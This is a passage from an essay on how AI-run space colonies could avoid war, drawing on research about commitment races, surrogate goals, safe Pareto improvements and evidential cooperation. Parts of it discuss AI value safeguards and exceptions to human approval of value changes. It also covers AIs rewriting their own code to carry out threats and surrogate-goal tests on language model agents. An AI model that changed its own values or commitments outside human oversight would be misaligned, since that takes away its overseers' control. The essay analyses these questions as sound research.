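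Readers of Stone's first essay raised other doubts. One, who went through his list of ten dangers item by item, expected an advanced civilization to notice hostile self-replicating machines and destroy them before they grew too powerful. He also expected defence to have the advantage against superintelligent AIs and aliens, and doubted that the collapse of one society would spread to the others. He took no firm view on several stranger items, such as time travel and changes to the laws of physics. He still worried about vacuum decay, but noted that the survey behind Stone's 50% estimate asked whether it was possible in principle, and that the experts thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it.

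Other readers proposed ways to stop the reckless colony. One suggested the travelling AI monitors mentioned earlier. Another argued that superintelligent AI will almost certainly exist before any interstellar civilization, and will control what that civilization's colonies can do. Stone replied that the first launch is the decisive moment, and that it could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

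The sequel explores gentler forms of control. One is a monitor in every colony that can't stop anything but warns the neighbours about dangerous equipment. If the nearest neighbours are ten light-years away, the warning takes ten years to arrive and help takes at least another ten, so this works only if the equipment takes more than 20 years to build. Another is a limit on how much energy and matter any civilization may own, set below what it would take to cause a disaster. Several civilizations could get around this limit by pooling their resources. Stone also considers sending machines that gather resources but never create an independent society. Such machines would be much easier to bind, but this option gives up most of what settlers would want from other stars.

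Preventing careless experiments requires the separate ban discussed earlier, and the remaining risk depends on how many colonies lack it. If the ban works perfectly in 90% of a million colonies, the 63% risk of disaster falls to about 10%. But if the total later grows to 100 million colonies and 10% still lack the ban, those 10 million make disaster almost certain.

### What a pledge shared at launch would change

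Sister colonies begin with something that aliens lack, which is good reason to believe each other. Suppose a colony is 99% sure at launch that its sister carries a working pledge, and that each century brings a 1% chance that the sister has lost it. After $t$ centuries its confidence is

$$b(t) = 0.99 \times 0.99^{\,t}$$

In the earlier Hobbesian-trap example, a colony that otherwise saw even odds of an attack needed a little over 20% confidence, and its confidence would stay above that level for about 16,000 years. A colony that was otherwise 90% sure of an attack needed about 56% confidence, which would last for 5,700 years. Sister colonies could have their first disputes within about 1,000 years, early enough that their shared origin could still help them avoid conflict. But nobody knows how quickly colonies would lose their pledges, and at a loss rate of 10% per century, the two periods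 shrink to about 1,500 and 550 years.

A colony can predict a neighbour's behaviour by keeping an unaltered copy of the original AI, describing the neighbour's situation to it and seeing what the copy would do. This works for as long as the neighbour still resembles the original. Shared knowledge of the design is also a risk, because a sister colony that turned hostile would know which attacks the original defences couldn't stop.

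A shared pledge prevents some misunderstandings between colonies. If it specifies how an approaching ship must brake and which objects a colony may shoot down, each side knows in advance what the other will treat as an attack. Strangers with no shared pledge would have to infer this from each other's behaviour.

The pledge becomes less useful once colonies interpret its text differently, and Torres's second step suggests how this could happen. If one colony's people become software while its neighbour's remain biological, the neighbour may decide that software can't feel anything and conclude that a pledge protecting "people" or "conscious beings" no longer applies to the software colony. The makers could instead protect anything descended from a listed launch, whatever it has become. Colonies could check descent as long as the records survived, but aliens would need separate protection.

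Groups that break away from a colony also complicate a non-aggression pledge. If a tenth of a colony's population moves to the outer comets and declares independence, and the colony uses force to bring them back, it may call this policing, while the rebels call it an attack on another colony. The American Civil War was a dispute of this kind between states that had shared a constitution for over 70 years. Crawford blames the war on slavery, which the constitution had left unresolved, and agrees with a scholar who thinks the union prevented many other wars. The makers of a pledge should avoid a similar omission by settling, before any seed leaves, how a group becomes a separate colony. Counting any group that holds territory would stop the colony from retaking a power station from criminals, while requiring the parent colony's consent would leave rebels unprotected whenever it refused.

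A pledge shared at one launch also doesn't bind seeds launched later. A pledged seed travelling at 10% of the speed of light would take 500 years to reach a star 50 light-years away. An unpledged seed launched 300 years later at half the speed of light would arrive first and have a century to build before the pledged one landed.

Overtaking could also help the pledge. Stone suggests that faster ships could catch up with early settlers and invite them to accept a common system of government. The settlers are most likely to accept while they are few and still need help from Earth. Forethought's warning about late nightwatchmen applies to any ship that arrives after that.

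## Commitment races, surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

A seed's makers decide before launch how it will treat neighbours whose own rules nobody at home can know. Research on bargaining between AI systems examines what goes wrong when agents commit themselves without knowing each other's commitments, and how they might limit the damage. None of it is about space colonization, so applying it to seeds is an extension.

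### Two colonies and 100 stars

Suppose two colonies want the same 100 unoccupied stars. Each can insist on 60 or yield. If both yield, they take 50 each. If both insist, they go to war, which ruins 60 of the stars and leaves each side with 20.

| Chicken | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **First yields** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **First insists** | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

This is a game of *chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, each colony does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour. It should insist only if it thinks the chance that its neighbour will insist is below one third. If a colony could prove that it will insist whatever its neighbour does, it would get 60 stars, because the neighbour would rather have 40 than 20. A driver can make the same kind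 of commitment by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who judge actions only by their consequences threaten anyone likely to give in, and themselves give in to threats they believe. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do, even if it has hardly thought about what to commit to. In this *commitment race*, both agents can lose if they commit without knowing about each other's commitments. DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

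Being first in a commitment race depends more on what each side knows when it commits than on the date. An old colony that has left its demands open yields before a newcomer arrives if it can predict that the newcomer will never give way.

Trying to resist bullies can also lead to war. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs bind themselves to punish unfair demands but use different formulas for fairness. Suppose two colonies are dividing 100 stars. Colony A values every star equally, while colony B's satisfaction grows only with the square root of the number of stars it holds. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives A 67 stars and B 33. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, gives A 62 and B 38. If A follows the first and B the second, they claim 105 stars between them, and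 each goes to war against what it considers a bully.

An obvious objection is that an advanced AI would see such a disaster coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit first pushes an AI to decide before it knows enough. He also expects AIs to carry out extreme threats more reliably than people, because AIs can rewrite their own code. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

### Committing before meeting anyone

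A seed's makers bind it irrevocably at launch, before they know whether it has any neighbours. It may meet its first one 1,000 or a billion years later.

The seed also gains little from committing early, because a commitment influences only those who learn of it or predict it before making their own. If two distant civilizations launch seeds with fixed demands, neither seed gains an advantage by committing first, but they can still go to war. Rival states on Earth, however, can hear each other's announcements before launch. One might hurry to announce that its seeds will always insist on 60 stars out of 100, so that the others design theirs to yield.

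The danger depends on what the makers bind the seed to do. Two seeds that are unconditionally pledged never to attack cannot fight each other, however little their makers knew. But if each seed must insist on 60 stars when there are too few for both, they will fight. It therefore makes sense to fix the pledge before launch and leave the demands open for as long as possible.

Two colonies can each keep a no-first-use pledge as their makers wrote it and still fight, if the pledges allow retaliation but define an attack differently. Suppose colony A counts taking a claimed star as an attack, while colony B counts only destruction. B settles a star that A has claimed, and A retaliates. B sees this as an unprovoked attack and fires back.

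A seed could instead insist on 60 unless it finds that its neighbour is committed to doing the same. DiGiovanni points out that an AI might reject this because a neighbour that knew about the exception would commit to a high demand, and the seed would end up with 40.

### Following the plan one would have made earlier

Some researchers hope that a different way of making decisions would end such races. An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, even if another action now looks better. The usual example is a bet offered by someone who can predict the agent's behaviour. If a fair coin lands tails, the agent receives \$1,000, but only if it would have paid \$100 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth

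$$\tfrac12 \times 1{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times 100 = 450$$

dollars on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses \$100. An ordinary agent refuses, while an updateless one pays.

The same reasoning could help a seed keep its pledge if it arrives next to a weak neighbour it could easily conquer. Sparing weak neighbours may have been the best policy to choose before launch, because strong neighbours would destroy any seed they predicted would conquer weak ones. If so, an updateless seed would spare the weak neighbour even without a rule that forced it to.

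However, an updateless policy is only as good as the beliefs behind it. In the game over 100 stars, suppose most neighbours can predict the seed's policy and respond to it, while a share $p$ insist no matter what. If the seed always insists, the first kind yield and it gets 60, but the stubborn kind fight and it gets 20. If it yields to anyone who insists, both kinds insist and it gets 40. Always insisting is better on average when

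$$60(1-p) + 20p > 40, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \tfrac12$$

Makers who never considered stubborn neighbours would in effect set $p$ to zero, and their seed would go to war with every stubborn neighbour it met. Such neighbours may be common, since any seed launched with a fixed demand counts as stubborn.

*Open-minded* updatelessness is meant to fix this. When the agent discovers a possibility it had never considered, it works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the seed decides that it should have expected 60% of neighbours to be stubborn, it yields and gets 40 stars instead of 20. But a neighbour that would have backed down can exploit this by insisting, so that the seed discovers the possibility of stubborn neighbours and yields. The seed then gets 40 stars when it could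 have had 60. Defenders accept this loss because a seed that had been aware of stubborn neighbours all along would have chosen the same policy. Critics answer that the race continues, with each side now trying to influence which possibilities the other considers.

A more basic criticism is that no version removes the need to decide which facts should affect the seed's actions. Responding to a neighbour's demands can avoid a war but leaves the seed open to exploitation, while ignoring them reduces that risk but can lead to war. The better choice depends on what the seed believed at the start, and updateless seeds with different starting beliefs can choose incompatible policies. More intelligence might not help, since the neighbours may be more intelligent too, just as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself. Others expect superintelligences to coordinate anyway.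 This seems less likely for seeds from different civilizations, whose starting beliefs come from separate histories.

### How a rival could exploit an unconditional pledge

A colony that unconditionally pledges never to attack lets every neighbour know that it will not go to war over unoccupied stars. Suppose colony A makes this pledge and colony B then settles 90 of 100 disputed stars. A can object, but it can't expel B without breaking the pledge. Without the pledge, B might have stopped at 60 for fear of a war that left it with 20.

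B can also demand stars where A already lives and threaten war if A refuses. A may defend itself, but it can't strike B's home. B therefore risks only the forces it sends, and may hope that A will give up a few stars to avoid the damage.

If the pledge allows A to defend what it occupies, A can resist without attacking anyone. It settles some of the disputed stars first and leaves B to decide whether to start a war. A could do this just often enough to make greed unprofitable. If A considers 50 stars fair and B demands $d$, A accepts with a probability $a$ that keeps B's average at or below 50:

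$$a\,d + 20(1-a) \le 50, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \le \frac{30}{d-20}$$

A would accept a demand for 60 stars 75% of the time and a demand for 90 only 43% of the time. B then gains nothing by asking for more than 50, as long as it learns of this policy before fixing its demand. If B has already committed to asking for 60, perhaps because it thinks 60 is fair, the two colonies still fight a quarter of the time.

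### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a goal that makers add to an AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the makers care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across.

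Suppose a neighbour threatens to destroy one of a colony's habitats unless the colony gives up ten stars. If the colony's AI dislikes the creation of a certain metal sphere slightly more than the loss of the habitat, the neighbour can threaten to make the sphere instead. The AI is about as likely to give in as before, so the neighbour loses nothing by changing its threat. If the AI refuses and the neighbour carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere rather than a destroyed habitat.

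The AI has to respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way. If it gives in to sphere threats less often, neighbours will go back to threatening habitats. If it gives in much more often, extortion becomes more profitable. The neighbour also needs a reason to switch to sphere threats. DiGiovanni suggests that the AI could give in to a sphere threat as readily as to a habitat threat that would be slightly worse for the neighbour to carry out.

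In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides often don't know how attractive each threat is compared with the other. Platinum might be abundant around one star and scarce around the next.

The neighbour must also believe that the AI cares about the sphere. Once it does, the AI has reason to hide this, because telling others invites threats. Baumann suggests giving an AI its surrogate goal from the start, which is easy with a seed. Rivals who inspect the seed before launch could see the goal, but a stranger ten light-years away could not. The makers also have to stop the AI from deleting the goal later, or from adding a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Baumann suggests making the AI value keeping its goals as they are.

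Choosing a surrogate goal is harder when there are many colonies. A single threat to Earth might influence 100 sister colonies at once. If each colony has a different surrogate goal, a threatener would need 100 separate threats to have the same effect, so it may prefer to threaten Earth.

Even a working surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion, since the colony may still give up its ten stars. It could also create a new kind of extortion among pledged colonies. Making a platinum sphere is not an attack, so a neighbour could threaten to make one without breaking its pledge. Makers who use surrogate goals would want the pledge to forbid threats as well as attacks.

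Researchers have started testing surrogate goals in language model agents. They try to make an agent respond to a threat to burn money as it would respond to a threat to spend the same amount on hurting its owner.

### Replacing a war with a simulation

Surrogate goals are one form of *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to send an army or only the country's leader, and whether to demand the desert or let the other country have it. If both countries send armies to demand it, they fight a devastating war.

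The parliaments can avoid this without guessing what the commissions would do. Each tells its commission to send only a leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed rival. The commissions now face the same choices as before under different names, so they should demand or yield as they would have done without the instructions. If both demand the desert, two leaders turn up and nobody dies. This assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse in every case, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

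In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, only one side has to change. One robot is tempted to steal a shared resource, so a second robot guards it, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second can stop guarding. A non-aggression pledge that lets a neighbour build fewer weapons would work in much the same way.

Colonies could also agree to simulate a war and honour the result. Medieval armies sometimes let two champions fight to spare everyone else. In the dispute over 100 stars, each colony still demands 60, but if the demands clash, they run the simulation instead of fighting. If each colony is equally likely to win and the winner takes all 100 stars, each gets 50 on average.

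| If both colonies demand 60 | Winner gets | Loser gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real war | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulated war, winner takes all | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Simulated war, winner takes 75 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

Under winner-takes-all, each colony does better on average than in a real war, but the loser gets nothing, when a real war would have left it with 20. The loser therefore has reason to reject the result and start fighting. If the loser gets 25 instead, the average is still 50, but both colonies do better than in a real war whoever wins, and neither gains by breaking the agreement.

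The colonies also have to choose the lottery's odds. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, mention a lottery that gives each side a disputed territory with the probability that it would have won the war. To calculate that probability, colonies would have to reveal their strength, which Fearon's work suggests they would avoid or lie about. Even odds don't require this information, and a stronger colony might accept them if war is destructive enough. If the winner of a war took all 40 surviving stars, even a colony certain to win would prefer an even chance at the original 100, which averages 50. If 70 stars survived, a colony with more than a 71% chance of winning would rather fight.

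Some SPIs need no simulation. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one AI demands half of the control over a new superintelligence, and another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They agree that if their demands clash, they will still struggle for control but won't use the device. Two colonies could similarly agree to spare inhabited habitats in any war between them.

### Why cheaper conflict can lead to higher demands

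An SPI is safe only if the agents would have made the same demands without it. If they know a clash will do less harm, they have more reason to risk one. Economists call this *moral hazard*. For example, people with fire insurance may take less care to prevent fires.

Let $f$ be the number of stars each colony gets when both insist on 60. As long as $f$ is below 40, there is a balance at which neither colony gains by changing how often it insists. The chance $p$ that each insists, and the number of stars each gets on average, are then

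$$p = \frac{10}{50-f} \qquad\qquad \text{average} = 50 - 10p$$

With a real war, $f$ is 20, and each colony insists a third of the time and averages 46.7 stars. If an agreement makes war much less destructive and raises $f$ to 39, each colony insists 91% of the time and its average falls to 40.9 stars. Both colonies end up worse off because they clash so much more often.

A full simulated war avoids this loss among colonies that take part. It raises $f$ to 50, so both always insist and average 50. But insisting on 100 stars is now no worse for them than insisting on 60, and they may carry the habit into disputes with outsiders. If a colony is more than two thirds sure that a simulation will replace the war, it does best to insist whatever it expects its neighbour to do. The two will fight a real war if it is wrong about the simulation and the neighbour also insists.

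*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a scheme that would leave the temptation to insist unchanged. In the stars example, the two colonies agree that if both insist, they won't fight, but each still gets only 20 stars. A third colony gets the other 60 and pays for this right in advance. If it expects each side to insist a third of the time, and so both to insist one time in nine, the right is worth about 6.7 stars. The two colonies share the payment, which raises their average from 46.7 stars to 50.

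The third colony must have no way to influence the dispute, because it would profit from a clash. It must also trust that it can collect 60 stars from neighbours who may by then be much stronger. Two separate pairs of colonies could avoid the advance payment if each pair promised the other whatever its own dispute would have wasted.

### Which seeds could use an SPI

DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents that act through programs able to read each other's code. A *renegotiation program* first checks whether the other program will also renegotiate. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise each follows its original plan. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no agent expects to lose by using such a program.

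For two colonies, the result depends on four main conditions.

- *Participation independence.* Each colony's demands are the same as if its neighbour had refused to take part. Otherwise, agreeing to a simulated war could make the neighbour ask for more.
- *Beliefs about those who refuse.* Each colony expects that neighbours who refuse will not bargain harder against it because it is willing to take part. DiGiovanni's agenda notes a possible problem, which is that neighbours may know only that a colony uses SPIs and treat all such colonies as soft.
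- *Verifiable counterfactual behaviour.* Each colony can check what the other would have done in different circumstances. To know that its willingness didn't raise its neighbour's demand to 60, a colony has to know what the neighbour would have demanded otherwise.
- *Agreement on which SPI to use.* If one colony insists on a simulation and the other on a lottery, they are back in a game of chicken.

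The agenda also discusses *foreknowledge independence*, a stricter condition that requires a colony to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its neighbour would refuse. A colony that demands 60 from everyone meets the first condition but fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50 had it known that no simulation would take place. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

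| Condition | Seeds whose makers inspected them together | Sister colonies much later | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation independence | The makers can fix how seeds set demands | Yes, if neither has changed that code | True of demands fixed before contact, but hard to prove |
| Beliefs about those who refuse | The makers can forbid harder bargaining | Depends on how far they have diverged | Little to go on |
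| Verifiable counterfactual behaviour | Largely, through inspection and tests | Partly, using a stored copy of the original AI | No |
| Agreement on which SPI | Written into every seed | Yes, if both still read it the same way | Only if the same one occurs to both |

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents choose their programs independently. Civilizations that have never heard of each other meet this assumption, but this advantage doesn't help them much because they still can't read each other's code.

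A different kind of SPI requires less insight into the other side's AI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway. Each writes down whether it would send its navy or only announce a claim, and both reveal their choices at the same time. They have promised to act in the real world according to a table that turns each pair of choices into a better result. For instance, if both would have sent their navies, each loses 5.5 points instead of 10.

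Colonies ten light-years apart could exchange encrypted choices and then the keys, which would take 20 years. Each could later see whether the other had given up the stars it promised to, but could not enforce the promise just by watching. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest courts and reputation for enforcement, but colonies would have no shared court and little reputation among strangers. If both colonies came from Earth, nightwatchmen at each one could enforce the promises between them.

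DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem of choosing an SPI. Each side lists every fallback it would accept and adjusts its list to the other's, and then they take an option that appears on both lists. Under further assumptions about beliefs, this guarantees each side at least its worst result among the outcomes that waste nothing. In the game over 100 stars, each colony is guaranteed 40, twice what war would leave it. But if either colony could demand all 100, the other would be guaranteed nothing.

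When there are more ways to share the gains, players also have more to disagree about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. When players could pay each other, their newer methods found improvements far more often than earlier ones. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on one improvement.

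### What to settle before launch

Rival makers on Earth are in the best position to use SPIs, because they can choose the rules before their seeds have anything to fight over. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies a similar choice, in which someone picks the game Alice and Bob will play without knowing how they would play it. The makers would have to agree on what replaces a war, who runs any simulation and how much the loser keeps. They would also have to agree on how seeds set their demands. Ideally, seeds would set them as if the fallback did not exist.

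DiGiovanni's agenda suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if an AI adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. If the AI sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will do no real harm, it has little reason to keep those demands modest.

The makers may also rule out SPIs by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who, as a precaution, forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. A seed has a similar problem from the day it lands, because getting an answer from home takes years at best. The safeguards that protect its pledge from value drift could also stop it from accepting a neighbour's proposal for a harmless substitute for war.

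DiGiovanni's remedy is an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. In a seed, this exception would have to be narrow, because a hostile neighbour allowed to propose changes to the seed's values could describe removing the pledge as an improvement for both sides. It would be safer to install the surrogate goal or the simulation rule before launch and let the seed decide only whether to use it. This would work between seeds that carry the same rule, but they could not accept a better one from a stranger.

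## Evidential reasons to keep peace with civilizations never met

Most of the reasons for restraint so far depend on a victim that fires back, a witness that responds, or a neighbour that trusts the pledge. A seed that finds a weak civilization with nobody else in sight has none of these reasons. Some decision theorists would still advise it to keep the peace, because its choice is evidence of what similar reasoners elsewhere are choosing. Caspar Oesterheld makes the fullest case in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He discusses meetings between civilizations but not built-in pledges, so most of what follows about seeds extends his argument.

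### Choosing against a near-copy

Suppose two seeds of the same design settle neighbouring stars. Each must choose whether to raid the other, and news of the other's choice can't arrive before it chooses. Each seed gains 5 if the other leaves it alone and loses 2 if it gives up its own raid. Each therefore gets 3 if both keep the peace and nothing if both raid.

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only the effects of its actions. Its raid cannot change what the other seed has decided, and raiding is worth 2 more either way, so it raids. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* also treats its action as evidence about things it cannot affect, and chooses the action that would lead it to expect the best outcome. The other seed runs nearly the same program on nearly the same problem, so if this seed decides to raid, the other probably has too.

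Let $c$ be the cost of keeping the peace and $b$ the benefit to each seed when the other keeps it. Write $P(\text{peace}\mid\text{raid})$ for the chance that the other seed is peaceful, given that this one raids. The evidential seed keeps the peace when

$$b\,P(\text{peace}\mid\text{peace}) - c > b\,P(\text{peace}\mid\text{raid})$$

which rearranges to

$$P(\text{peace}\mid\text{peace}) - P(\text{peace}\mid\text{raid}) > \frac{c}{b}$$

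Here $c/b$ is 0.4. If the seeds make the same choice 80% of the time, the left side is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and keeping the peace is worth 2 on average while raiding is worth 1. If they match only 65% of the time, the left side is 0.3, and keeping the peace is worth 1.25 while raiding is worth 1.75. Sister seeds start out as near-copies, so this reason for peace is strongest just after launch and weakens as they diverge.

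Philosophers disagree about whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. Oesterheld cites a survey about Newcomb's problem, in which an accurate predictor has already decided whether to reward the player. About 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one. Experiments cannot settle the question, because if a seed and its copy both keep the peace, a causal theorist can say the copy would have done so anyway.

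### Oesterheld's argument

Oesterheld extends this reasoning to civilizations that can never meet. He called the idea *multiverse-wide superrationality*, and researchers now call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. It has five main premises.

1. The universe contains a vast number of civilizations too far apart to affect each other. This would follow if space is infinite, as a popular cosmological model has it.
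2. Some of them reason about such choices much as we do, so our choice is evidence of theirs.
3. They have different aims from ours, and some of those aims concern places they will never reach.
4. Each can learn or guess enough about the others' aims to serve them, at a cost smaller than the benefit.
5. Evidence about distant choices is a reason to act, even though the act does not cause them.

If all five premises hold, a seed that respects the aims of strangers nearby should expect more strangers elsewhere to respect its makers' aims. The fourth premise is easy to defend in the case of peace, since nearly every civilization would prefer not to be destroyed.

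The second premise does not require other civilizations to be near-copies of ours. Suppose our cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion civilizations cooperates by only one percentage point. Oesterheld points out that we should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

### Why large numbers are not enough

That figure is less decisive than it looks. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the argument as a bargaining game between players of different types. A type is a set of aims and circumstances, and players are unsure of each other's types. With very many players, a compromise benefits type $t$ when

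$$\sum_{t'\neq t} p(t'\mid t)\,g_{t'} \;\ge\; p(t\mid t)\,\ell$$

Here $p(t'\mid t)$ is the probability that a player of type $t$ assigns to any given other player being of type $t'$. The gain $g_{t'}$ is how much one player of type $t'$ advances $t$'s aims by joining the compromise, and the loss $\ell$ is how much one player of type $t$ sets those aims back by joining.

The number of civilizations cancels out of the calculation. A seed's restraint is evidence that strangers will hold back too, but it is also evidence that distant civilizations sharing its aims will each give up a conquest. Adding civilizations increases both the gain from strangers' restraint and the loss from those forgone conquests.

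Whether the seed should show restraint depends on $r$, the ratio of how much its choice reveals about strangers to how much it reveals about those who share its aims. If the two groups are equally large, restraint is worthwhile when $r > c/b$, which is the earlier rule with a ratio in place of a difference. Lukas Finnveden guesses in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* that $r$ is at least 10% for humans with different values. At 10%, a seed should spare a neighbour if being spared is worth more than ten times what a conquest is worth. That could often be true, because the conqueror gains one more star system while the victims lose everything.

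The argument gives much weaker support for sharing unclaimed stars. Suppose there are two types of civilization. Each divides its resources between its own aims and the other's, and returns grow as the square root of the resources used. Treutlein's model then gives these results.

| Share of civilizations each believes to have the other's aims | Resources each gives to the other's aims | Gain for each |
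|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

If each side thinks it less likely that there are many cooperative strangers, it gives less and values what it receives less, so the gains from cooperation shrink roughly with the square of that probability. They shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster, as with logarithmic returns. A seed that doubts there are many cooperative strangers has little evidential reason to leave them half the galaxy, though it may still have reason not to destroy them.

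Treutlein also examines which outcomes evidential reasoners could settle on. In a *dependency equilibrium*, each player's choice is the best one given what it reveals about everyone else's. Mutual peace in a prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium. Mutual attack is another if both sides believe their choices are unconnected, and so is any arrangement that everyone prefers to pursuing only their own aims. The model therefore shows only that peace between evidential reasoners is possible.

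Peace among some civilizations might not protect the rest. Treutlein shows that two players can sometimes gain by cooperating in a way that leaves a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. For example, two expanding civilizations might respect each other's borders and divide up a weaker neighbour.

### Do strangers reason as we do?

Oesterheld supports the second premise by arguing that skill at reaching goals is separate from the goals themselves. Agents with very different values can use the same decision theory, so their choices can be linked.

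The limited evidence from humans is discouraging. In 1983 the writer Douglas Hofstadter put a many-player prisoner's dilemma to 20 friends and colleagues, hoping that they would all cooperate because they were all rational. Fourteen defected, and of the six who cooperated, one had flipped a coin and another did not want to appear in print as a defector.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the idea should change what humans or early AIs do, and thinks it probably shouldn't change what superintelligences do either. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, $r$ in the rule above would be close to zero, and a seed would have almost no evidential reason to spare strangers.

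Finnveden thinks human choices reveal less about distant AIs whose aims differ from their makers' than about evolved aliens, because AIs' minds and situations are less like ours. A seed's choices could reveal more about such AIs than about evolved aliens, because the seed is itself an AI sent to settle stars and may have more in common with another civilization's seeds than with the biological species that built them.

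Oesterheld observes that when an agent does something for a particular reason, this is no evidence about agents who do not care about that reason. If a seed spares a neighbour only because an unbreakable rule forces it to, its restraint is evidence about other seeds with such rules and hardly anything else. The makers' decision to install the rule is more informative, because other makers face the same decision. Finnveden estimates that evidential cooperation could make it about 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to work on getting misaligned AIs to treat alien civilizations well, including any they meet in space.

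Makers who install a pledge with a secret clause allowing conquest should expect other makers to do the same. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player named Dennis decides that the rational policy for everyone is to cooperate unless their name is Dennis. The other players have the same reason to make exceptions for themselves, so Dennis should expect them to defect.

### When a seed knows it is the strongest

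Oesterheld imagines a leader whose civilization finds a primitive one for the first time. The leader's advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. Most civilizations in this universe hide to some extent, so nobody knows who is strongest. Oesterheld argues that the leader should refuse if the civilizations' decisions are correlated strongly enough. The primitive civilization can never do anything in return, but a stronger one that reasons the same way may be about to decide whether to destroy the leader's civilization.

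This works like a ladder on which each player can help only the player below. If nobody knows their own position, each player has reason to help, since somebody above them will probably make the same choice. But if everyone knows their position, the player at the top has no reason to help, because nobody is above them. The second player can predict this and stops helping too, and the same reasoning applies to each player further down.

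In the example of the two seeds, suppose a seed thinks there is a probability $s$ that somebody stronger will decide its fate. Restraint is then worthwhile only when $0.6\,s > 0.4$, which means $s$ must be above two thirds. A seed that has searched its galaxy for a million years and found only weaker civilizations may put $s$ far lower. If it cares only about itself, it no longer has an evidential reason for peace. If its aims extend across the universe, it still has some reason, because strong civilizations elsewhere are deciding whether to spare weak ones that share its aims.

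A civilization that learns its position can still keep its reason to keep peace if it follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand, as an updateless agent does. A pledge fixed at launch has a similar effect, because the makers choose it before they know whether any of their seeds will be strong or weak. Treutlein's model likewise assumes that players commit once and learn nothing later that would change the compromise.

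Information about other civilizations can also remove the reason for peace. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker tells a player that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. If the postal worker is reliable, the player's own choice is no longer much evidence of what the others will do. Similarly, if a seed has already seen a neighbour destroy somebody, being peaceful itself doesn't make that attack any less likely to have happened. The better a seed's telescopes, the less evidence its choices provide about the civilizations it can see, though they may still provide evidence about those it can't see.

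### Berserkers and other outsiders

A seed's restraint is almost no evidence of how berserkers, machines that attack whatever they find, will behave. Berserkers are not weighing the same decision, so their behaviour does not depend on the considerations that influence the seed's choice. In Treutlein's model, believing that some players are non-cooperators only reduces the weight of their type.

A berserker, a machine whose goal is to destroy all life, would not be much safer if it reasoned evidentially. Oesterheld imagines 20 sadists who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma so that they all get more time to torture people. Berserkers could similarly cooperate with each other, but they would have almost nothing to trade with a civilization that wants to live.

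Oesterheld accepts that evidential cooperators may exclude agents who do not cooperate for evidential reasons. This lets a colony fight berserkers without giving others a reason to attack it. But the exclusion also covers harmless civilizations that follow causal decision theory or have never thought about the subject. The evidential argument therefore does not require a pledge that protects everyone, and makers who want to protect these civilizations need another reason, such as concern for their inhabitants.

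The argument does not clearly favour an unconditional pledge either. Oesterheld considers an evidential cooperator that deals repeatedly with a local neighbour who does not share its reasoning. If the cooperator never responds to defection, the neighbour does best by always defecting, so some punishment may be justified. A pledge that allows such punishment is closer to a no-first-use pledge.

### Norms that many civilizations might share

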